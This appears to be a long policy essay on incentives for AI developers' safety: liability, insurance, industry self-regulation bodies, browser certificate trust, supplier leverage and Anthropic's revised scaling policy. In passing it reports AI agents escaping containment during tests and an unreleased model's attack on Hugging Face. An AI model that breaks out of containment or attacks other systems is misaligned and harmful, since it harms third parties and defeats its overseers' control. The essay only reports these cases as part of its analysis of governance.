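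The outcome depends on the liability rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider the containment system reasonable, the developer can spend $20 million on it and owe nothing after an accident. Without the system, its expected loss is $30 million, so it installs the system. Shavell showed that negligence therefore gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, which may be hard while experts still disagree about how to test a model.

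The largest developers could probably survive a $10 billion judgment, since investors value them at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The judgment-proof problem matters more for smaller developers and for much larger disasters. A disaster might also sharply reduce the value of a company's shares just when it needed to sell some to pay victims.

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance. If the developer with $3 billion had to insure the full $10 billion, the $20 million containment system would cut its premium by $50 million, so it would buy the system. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the system is installed and works. Otherwise the premium stays the same with or without the system, and the developer has no financial reason to install it.

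Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers and making them pay part of each loss. Shavell (2004) concluded in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. In the second case, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better.

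A $50 million policy causes little moral hazard at a company facing a $10 billion loss, because the company still bears nearly all of the loss. The low coverage limits of 2026 therefore do little harm, but they also give insurers little influence. Higher limits would increase that influence, but they would also create more moral hazard if insurers could not inspect properly.

### Whether insurers have made anyone safer

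Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence probably comes from workplace insurance. American employers generally have to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, and insurers adjust each employer's premium to its injury record. There is some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, and fire insurers helped write building codes.

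Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that such examples make insurers look more useful than they are. Insurance tends to make people careless, so an insurer that requires a factory owner to install sprinklers may only be undoing carelessness that the policy caused. They call this damage control. They argue that insurers face serious obstacles to making customers safer than they would have been without insurance.

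An insurer may lose customers by being strict. If it demands a $2 million audit in return for a $250,000 discount, a developer will choose a competitor that demands nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other failures that critics have documented. Some insurers underpriced risks to win business, and some encouraged customers to comply only on paper or to hide information.

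Both sides cite cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers with raising security standards by asking detailed questions and charging better-protected companies less. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study that Allen describes. They found that insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover, made shallow demands, and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

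The critics' case is stronger when applied to frontier AI. Workplace injuries are common, insurers can count them, and the law makes employers pay for them. Catastrophic accidents at AI developers would be rare, so an insurer might never learn whether the precautions it demanded had worked. Insurers could still do some good with ordinary AI failures, where claims are more frequent and customers are smaller.

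### What CSIS and AIUC propose

Trout, who works for AIUC, accepts much of this criticism. He argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He thinks it could help most in preventing catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because customers already give companies a reason not to sell faulty products. The evidence on pollution and financial misconduct suggests that reputation is also weakest in these cases.

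But Trout does not expect this to happen without government help. He wants lawmakers to require insurance against catastrophic AI losses and encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A single insurer could make strict demands without losing customers to a more lenient one. He would forbid developers to meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company owned by the developer it insures. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives. A captive may help a company manage its money, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to check the company's work.

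AIUC could gain business from compulsory insurance, but the single insurer Trout recommends might compete with it, and Trout says AIUC did not fund his research. Allen says AIUC already requires customers to obtain a certificate under AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. One named customer is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. The arrangement shows that an insurer can make testing a condition of cover, but not that it could impose the same condition on a frontier developer.

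Allen's CSIS paper makes four proposals:

- A national database of AI incidents would give insurers losses to price from. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, while a law would require them to report severe ones in sectors such as healthcare.
- State and federal officials would agree how broad AI exclusions should be and require insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
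- The government would prepare to share catastrophic losses with insurers and developers.
- Licensed outside organisations would check AI systems against published standards.

The proposal to share losses draws on American nuclear power, where each operator carries private insurance, the whole industry pays into a second layer of coverage after a major accident, and the government backs both. The industry's insurer also requires plant operators to belong to a peer-review body. For AI, a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI sketched a private layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

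Such a fund would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. If an accident at one of five developers caused a $20 billion loss and all five shared it equally, each of the other four would pay $4 billion. The developer responsible would also pay only $4 billion, so the fund would need to charge careless members more.

Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed checking organisations, paid for Allen's research. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own checkers will shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that licences and rules against conflicts of interest would reduce this danger. They probably would, but developers would still choose their own checkers.

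Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since some existing policies already pay AI claims and a specialist market is growing. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports, for example, that the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses using AI agents from January 2027. Abraham also thinks insurers will do little to make AI safer, and the two views could both be true.

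### Why insurers need liability law

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes. If a developer owes nothing for some kind of harm, its insurer expects to pay nothing and has no reason to offer a discount for preventing it. The developer also faces no uninsured loss from that harm. Both Δ*P* and Δ*U* are then zero, so the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on the containment system.

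The law on harm by AI agents is still unsettled. Stewarts explains that after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim's own cyber policy may well pay, but the developer's cover for professional mistakes would generally pay only if someone alleged that the developer had done something wrong. Showing that an agent had "gone rogue" would probably not be enough without evidence that the developer had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack.

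Contracts can also reduce what a developer owes its customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to Allen, though it gives customers separate protection against claims such as copyright infringement. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million may therefore recover only $1 million, so OpenAI's insurer has little reason to worry about the other $49 million.

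The victim's insurer has reason to worry about all of it, but it has no contract with the developer. It can tell a company like Hugging Face to improve its security, but it has no say in how OpenAI contains its agents. It could sue OpenAI to recover its money, but that again requires a court to find OpenAI liable.

Insurance without liability can even increase the danger to other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of heavy cars, which protect the people inside but do more damage to anyone they hit. An insurer will favour heavy cars if it pays only for its own driver's injuries, but it has to count injuries to other people if it also covers the driver's legal liability. Similarly, insurance that covered only a developer's own losses might encourage it to protect its own computers and neglect everyone else's.

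David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the Accord. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect executives against personal legal claims. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks argues that a safety problem reported internally under the Accord could in some circumstances give an insurer grounds to refuse that cover. Executives who might have to pay personally would have good reason to fix the problem, but they face that risk only if somebody can sue them. The company would also have reason to keep such problems out of written reports.

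Ben-Shahar and Logue studied areas where insurers work out the detailed precautions but courts still decide who is liable, and they never claimed that insurers could work without law. This arrangement might let a legislature avoid writing complicated safety rules for AI, but it would still need courts that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

The nearest exception in their work is eBay Motors, a marketplace for cars. It compensates buyers who lose money to a dishonest seller, up to $50,000, without waiting for a court to find the seller liable. It can charge sellers according to their records and expel those who cheat. Sellers accept this because they need access to eBay's customers. An insurer has no comparable power over a frontier developer, which can sell its models without insurance.

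## Rating and exclusion by an industry's own body

Competing companies sometimes set up a body to judge them all, or depend on a supplier that can judge and exclude them. American nuclear operators, American chemical makers and the companies that vouch for websites have each worked under such an arrangement, with results ranging from a large apparent gain in safety to no measurable gain. AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the Accord has added regular meetings of its signatories.

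### Why a rival's accident is worth preventing

Collective reputation is outsiders' opinion of a whole group, which each member's conduct affects but no member controls. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) was the first attempt to model it. It exists because people see each member's conduct imperfectly. They would judge each member on its own record if they could see everything it did, but no member would gain by behaving well if they saw nothing.

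In Tirole's model, a buyer offers a seller either a sensitive task or a safer one. The sensitive task is worth *H* to the buyer if the seller is honest and *D* if he cheats, while the safer task is worth *h* or *d*. Cheating matters more in the sensitive task, so *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If the buyer thinks the seller is honest with probability π, she offers the sensitive task when

π(*H* − *h*) ≥ (1 − π)(*d* − *D*).

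With values of 100, 60, 40 and −80, she needs to be at least 75% sure. She may know nothing bad about a seller and still be only 70% sure, because so many others in his trade have cheated. She then gives him the safer task however honest he has been, so he has less reason to stay honest. In Tirole's example, one burst of corruption can leave a group corrupt permanently, even after the people who started it have gone, and one short crackdown does not clean it up. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law. But a developer that expects the public to distrust every AI company, whatever that developer does, could likewise see less reason to stay honest.

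Companies therefore have a reason to care about one another's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), collected evidence that the damage spreads to rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. In these cases, the harm to rivals evidently outweighed any benefit from winning the troubled company's customers.

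A company is more likely to pay to police its rivals if it would bear a large share of the losses from an accident. Suppose an accident would wipe $200 billion off the value of an industry, and inspecting the most careless member would cut the yearly chance of one by a percentage point. The inspections are then worth $2 billion a year to the industry. A company with 30% of the industry's value gains $600 million a year and might pay for them alone, while a company with 1% gains $20 million and will probably leave it to others. King and Lenox made a similar point in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) about the chemical giant Du Pont, which had so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it gained by joining a clean-up even if smaller firms did nothing.

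King and Lenox also saw a weakness in agreements among chemical companies to pollute less. The companies make these agreements to protect their reputations, which they can also do by changing what people think. Fishermen who agree to fish less, by contrast, are protecting the fish, because they suffer directly if the fish run out.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Other operators realised that an accident anywhere in the country could turn the public against all of them, and that December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

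INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators and spends days watching people work as well as reading their paperwork. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public so that plant staff will talk freely, but at an annual conference its president shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. An executive's peers, whose opinion he probably values most, therefore see when his plant has done badly.

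The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant, also backs up INPO.

Safety improved a great deal. Emergency shutdowns, in which a reactor's protective systems stop it automatically, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, concludes that self-regulation was surprisingly successful. INPO's share of that success is hard to determine because the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

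King and Lenox draw on Rees's work to explain why the arrangement suited nuclear power. There were few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a neighboring utility, and it could share what it had learned without helping a rival. Rees called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission inspected the plant and shut it down.

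### How Peach Bottom ignored its peers

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, had executives who resisted INPO for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the regulator with a note accepting that management had failed.

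INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. It returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives became defensive, so he wrote again. In April 1986 he met them privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. He was particularly concerned that nobody had trained the operators on similar mistakes at other plants. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their work. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and upgraded the plant to a 4.

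On 31 March 1987 the Commission ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's internal investigation then produced allegations that almost every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the previous months, and that some had played video games.

INPO had correctly identified bad management 27 months before the shutdown, but all it could do was send letters and inspectors. According to Pate, INPO learned how widespread the sleeping was only in May 1987, when the company told it. Operators presumably stay awake when inspectors are present, and an AI developer's staff could likewise behave better than usual while an assessor is visiting.

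The executives were slow to accept the problem even with the plant closed. In September 1987 the Commission's chairman, Lando Zech, gave them what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The company's chief operating officer told an industry adviser that the reaction was about what he had expected. INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. In October the chief executive asked an INPO team presenting its findings why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation until Pate insisted.

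By then Pate had bypassed the executives and written to the board. His letter became public, and within a few months the president had resigned and the chairman had taken early retirement. INPO's criticism therefore ended careers, while no one can point to a career that ended because of a safety breach at an AI developer. But when the directors read the letter, a federal agency had already closed their plant and would not let it reopen until they had fixed it.

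The Commission had also been slow. It criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive that November, but operators kept sleeping on duty. However, the Commission had powers that INPO lacked, which it could use when talking failed.

### What the chemical industry promised

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and in industry polls only people living close to a plant distinguished one company from another.

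The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. King and Lenox describe ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told a company to set targets for reducing waste but not what the targets should be, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's directors described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

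King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They did not have to rely on what companies said about the programme, because since 1987 the law has required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They gathered reports from 3,606 plants for 1987 to 1996 and weighted the more dangerous chemicals more heavily. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

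The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than similar companies that stayed out. This fits the theory that such companies have the most to gain from a better collective reputation, but also the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but they found no evidence in either test that membership helped. The second test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

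The industry's toxic emissions, weighted for danger, fell by nearly half over the decade, but this doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. After 1990, its members kept improving at about their old pace while the rest of the industry began improving faster. Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the reduction.

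A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join, and a company might join because its plants are hard to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an illustration. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow may find it cheaper to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressured it. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership.

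Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back roughly four years. The estimate would be biased if, for example, Dow used what it learned at plants in New Jersey to clean up plants in Louisiana, but that bias would make members look cleaner than they should.

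King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make pollution worse because membership works as a smoke screen. When every large company makes the same promises, outsiders have more trouble picking out the bad ones, so the bad ones feel less pressure.

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Companies in the programme therefore seem to have become safer while polluting more. One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and appears on the news, while an extra tonne of solvent in the air does not. If so, the programme helped most where companies already had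 other reasons to act.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, as its founders wanted. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. The industry may have earned some of that protection by reducing accidents, but the pollution results suggest it did not earn all of it. An industry body can restore its members' reputation without improving their conduct, which removes their reason to police one another.

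### What outside certification changed

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) traces how criticism like this eventually changed the rules. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, just a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. The association approved third-party certification in 2002, and from 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate and renew it every three years.

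Andrew King, who ran the early study with Lenox, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members. Responsible Care now had the checks, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions, on average, at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. They cite an earlier version of the emissions study as evidence that members' pollution fell after certification, so that version was apparently more favourable.

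Li and colleagues suggested in their draft that certification had little room to improve safety because plants already had their own reasons to prevent accidents. That may be right, but it can't explain the result for emissions. A likelier reason for that result is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have an excellent system for managing waste and still produce a lot of it. The Accord's auditors could end up doing the same, because they are supposed to check that a company's controls work, but nobody has yet said how safe a model has to be.

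### How browsers exclude a certificate issuer

The harshest punishment an industry imposes on its own members is in web security. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a digital statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address. A specialist company issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers and operating systems contain lists of the issuers they trust, and Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain the important ones. If an issuer is not on the list, the browser shows visitors a warning instead of the site. No website will pay for a certificate that frightens its customers away, so an issuer that the main browsers reject cannot sell its certificates.

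In the summer of 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar and produced more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on the email of people in Iran. DigiNotar, which had passed its regular audits, discovered the break-in in July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and told nobody. At the end of August, an Iranian user posted a question about a strange warning in Google's Chrome browser. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and a court declared it bankrupt in September.

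Outsiders could not have known about the false certificates earlier, because only the issuer knew what it had issued. Google engineers therefore designed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, which return a signed promise to include it. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without such promises. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can watch for certificates in its name that it never requested.

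The logs are hard to falsify. A log's operator computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. If the operator later alters or deletes an old entry, that last fingerprint changes, and anyone who kept the earlier one can prove that something is wrong. The operator can also prove that a given certificate is in the log. Each step halves the number of fingerprints, so this proof contains only about 30 of them for a log of a billion certificates.

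The logs soon revealed problems at a much bigger issuer. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, an American security company, had issued test certificates for Google's own addresses without permission. Outside researchers found more bad certificates in the logs in January 2017. Google then accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 were faulty, but Google did not need its agreement to act. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018. Symantec had issued something like 30% of the certificates on the web, and rejecting them all overnight would have broken a large part of the internet, so it was given more than a year, a delay DigiNotar did not get.

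In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large issuer, and Mozilla followed a month later. Entrust had repeatedly issued certificates that broke the technical rules, been slow to cancel them, and failed over several years to make the improvements it had promised. Nobody had hacked Entrust, and there was no sign that its mistakes had hurt anyone. Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

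Entrust's case is the most encouraging evidence that reputation could enforce AI safety norms. The company lost a business for breaking rules, even though there had been no accident and no court was involved. But browser makers have several advantages that are hard to reproduce. Their rules are so exact that a computer can check many of them. A bad certificate endangers the browser's own users, so Google and Mozilla are protecting their customers. They earn nothing from the issuers they remove, and a website can get a certificate elsewhere in minutes, often for free. A browser maker also does not have to persuade millions of people to shun an issuer, because when it removes the issuer from its list, their browsers stop accepting the issuer's certificates.

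Google issues certificates itself, so it sometimes judges competitors, which invites suspicion of bias. Browser makers reduce that suspicion by debating each case on public mailing lists, where the issuer can reply and anyone can look up the certificates in question.

### What AI developers have built so far

The Frontier Model Forum has added Amazon and Meta to its four founding members. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. This resembles one of INPO's more useful jobs, making sure that each plant's operators learn from mistakes at the others. If such sharing had worked well in 2026, a developer whose agents had escaped from a test could have warned its rivals to check their own.

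The Forum was not set up to inspect or rate its members. An applicant is supposed to show a commitment to safety, but a company that the Forum turned away or expelled could train and sell its models as before. The same was true of Responsible Care, since a company doesn't need to belong to a trade association to sell chemicals.

The Accord comes a little closer to the nuclear model. It provides for outside auditors and regular meetings, and the group is small enough for embarrassment to matter. The table compares it with the older schemes.

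| | Who inspects | Who sees the result | Heaviest penalty | State power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Staff of a common body and peers from other plants | The plant's executives, fellow chief executives and the insurer | Higher premiums, and an appeal to the board or the regulator | A federal agency that can close a plant |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care from 2005) | Independent certifiers | The company and the trade association | Expulsion from the association | Ordinary pollution and workplace law |
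| Web certificates | Auditors, browser makers and anyone who reads the logs | Everyone, for the certificates themselves | Loss of the whole business | Little, and browser makers do not need it |
| The Accord | An auditor that each company hires | The company's own board committee | None in the text | No federal safety statute, but some state and European rules |

The signatories could copy some of INPO's methods without waiting for Congress. They could hire one inspectorate instead of six auditors, have it use a single scale, and let it show the chief executives each other's results. This is plausible, since METR already assesses several developers. But nuclear operators could let each other's engineers into their control rooms because they did not really compete. A frontier developer would be showing its methods to competitors, and would probably insist on keeping the inspectors away from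 its newest systems, which most need inspection.

Even a good AI equivalent of INPO might fail to sway a stubborn executive. Philadelphia Electric's leaders received bad ratings, sat through private meetings and heard from fellow executives that they were wrong, yet they still thought the critics were exaggerating. An AI executive who believes his company is winning would find the same treatment easier to ignore, particularly if investors agree with him.

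### Who could cut off a frontier developer

A developer can do without the Forum, but it needs advanced chips and somewhere to run them to train a large model. In principle, the companies that supply these could act like a browser maker and refuse to serve a developer that broke a safety norm.

Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, has signed the Accord. When chips are scarce, it may lose little revenue by refusing one customer, because another will buy the same chips. But Nvidia has also invested in AI developers, so refusing to supply them would reduce the value of its shares in them. Chips it had already delivered would keep working, so a refusal would slow a developer's next model but leave the current one on sale. It would barely affect Google, which designs its own chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia and Google. It could hurt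 almost any developer by refusing to make chips, but it is further up the supply chain from the conduct it would have to judge.

Many models run in data centres rented from cloud companies, which have similar conflicts of interest. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. A cloud company that cut off its own partner would lose rental income and part of its investment. Google and xAI also run large data centres of their own, so no cloud company can cut them off.

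Suppliers have occasionally cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, within about three days of a crowd storming the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. They accused Parler of failing to control calls for violence. Parler went offline for about a month and never fully recovered. But it was a small customer, and keeping it had become embarrassing.

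App stores have been more lenient with a frontier AI developer than they were with Parler. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both apps were still in the stores when xAI restricted the feature later that month. The threat of removal may have influenced xAI's decision, but outsiders can't easily tell. Removal would have been a milder penalty for xAI than it was for Parler, because people can reach a chatbot through its website and businesses connect to the model directly.

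A supplier that wanted to enforce a norm would also need to know when somebody had broken it. Nvidia cannot tell from a chip order whether a biosecurity test took place. A public log modeled on the certificate logs could partly solve this problem. Before a model's release, assessors could sign a statement of which tests it had completed and enter the statement in the log. A cloud company could then refuse to run any commercial model without a signed statement. Each cloud company would have to decide this for itself, because competition law limits joint boycotts by rivals.

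Such a log would expose a skipped test almost at once, which nothing in AI does today. It would be much less useful for detecting a poor test. A computer can check whether a certificate has the right format, but deciding whether a week of biosecurity testing was enough takes an expert, and the developer will usually have its own expert who disagrees. The log would also miss a model that a developer uses only internally, on its own machines, as OpenAI was doing with the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

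## Competition and the rewriting of pledges

Competition among AI developers makes breaking a safety norm more profitable and makes later punishment matter less. It also gives a developer a respectable reason to loosen its own rules instead of breaking them openly.

### How a race changes the sums

Under the compliance condition, a developer keeps a safety norm if it would gain less by breaking it than it expects to lose afterwards. In the earlier example, the developer kept the norm because it would have gained 60 by breaking it and expected to lose 90. The same developer might also be racing for a prize worth 10,000, a century of its ordinary earnings. If skipping a safety test raises its chance of winning by two percentage points, its expected gain rises by 200, to 260.

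The race also weakens the threat of future punishment. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody wins outright. The winner may no longer need the people who would have punished it, and a loser may go out of business, so later punishment stops mattering to either. The developer's discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.63, which reduces the value of its future earnings from 900 to 170 and the expected loss from a breach from 90 to 17. Even if everyone saw the breach and nobody ever dealt with the developer again, it would gain 260 and lose only 170.

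These figures are too pessimistic if the prize depends on trust. Banks and governments might refuse to buy the winning model from a developer with a bad record, so a breach would put the 10,000 at risk too. A developer with a long lead can also accept a delay that would make a closer competitor lose the race. The pressure to break a pledge is strongest when several developers are nearly level and each thinks the next model could decide the race.

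### Harm that leaves nobody to punish

A boycott starts only after a breach. That was enough for the medieval merchants, because when an agent stole a cargo, other merchants were still there to refuse him work. But a boycott is useless against a breach that kills the people who would have joined it.

Suppose skipping a test carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the developer and kills everyone it deals with. Without a race, the developer's future earnings are worth 900, so its expected loss is 9. The threat of a boycott adds nothing, since nobody would be left to take part. The developer's expected loss would be the same if the accident only bankrupted it and hurt no one else. Executives would also die in the catastrophe, and most people value their lives above a company's profits. But fear of death will not restrain an executive who thinks the chance is one in a million, or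 who expects a rival to take the same gamble next month anyway.

People who rely on reputation would therefore have to punish the gamble before anyone knows how it turns out, by shunning a developer for skipping a test even when this had done no visible harm. Courts that can only award damages have the same difficulty, but a regulator can refuse permission in advance.

Luck makes it harder for reputation to enforce safety norms. A developer that takes a 1% risk of disaster twenty times has an 82% chance of avoiding one every time. If it does, its critics will have predicted twenty disasters that did not happen, and customers may reasonably start to ignore them.

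### Amending a rule instead of breaking it

A developer that finds its own safety framework too expensive can comply, break the rule quietly or change it. Suppose complying means a delay that costs 200, while a quiet breach has an expected loss of 90. If the developer changes the rule openly, everyone learns of it at once, but people tend to forgive a change that comes with an explanation. If the change costs the developer 3% of future earnings worth 900, the loss is 27. Changing the rule is then the cheapest choice, and it also removes the standard critics would have used to judge the developer later.

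Anthropic's safety framework of September 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was probably the most demanding in the industry, because the company pledged to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund compared the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI.

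| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, with an escape clause | No pledge to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First trigger for models that automate AI research | A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
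| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The old pledge always had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place in February 2026, and it added a promise to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguard if it works better and costs about the same.

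Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had lost interest in safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

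Competition was behind all of this. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it by arguing that the old policy had distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work while its rivals carried on, so its staff felt great pressure to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also doubts that such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down much unilaterally, and he would rather say so. He thinks fear of embarrassment and of a bad performance review can still push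 staff towards published goals, provided the goals are achievable.

Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, but his account fits the history. Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own policy, and it says the burden was reasonable. However, it changed the policy when complying might have meant stopping.

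Critics replied that Anthropic had gained people's trust by letting them believe the pledge was binding. Some said people had taken jobs at the company partly because of the pledge, though Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples. Williams and Freund think the pledge raised the reputational stakes, because releasing a dangerous model in defiance of it would have caused a scandal. They expect a risk report that admits the danger and explains why the company went ahead to attract much less attention. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They still ended up viewing the change more favourably than they had at first, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

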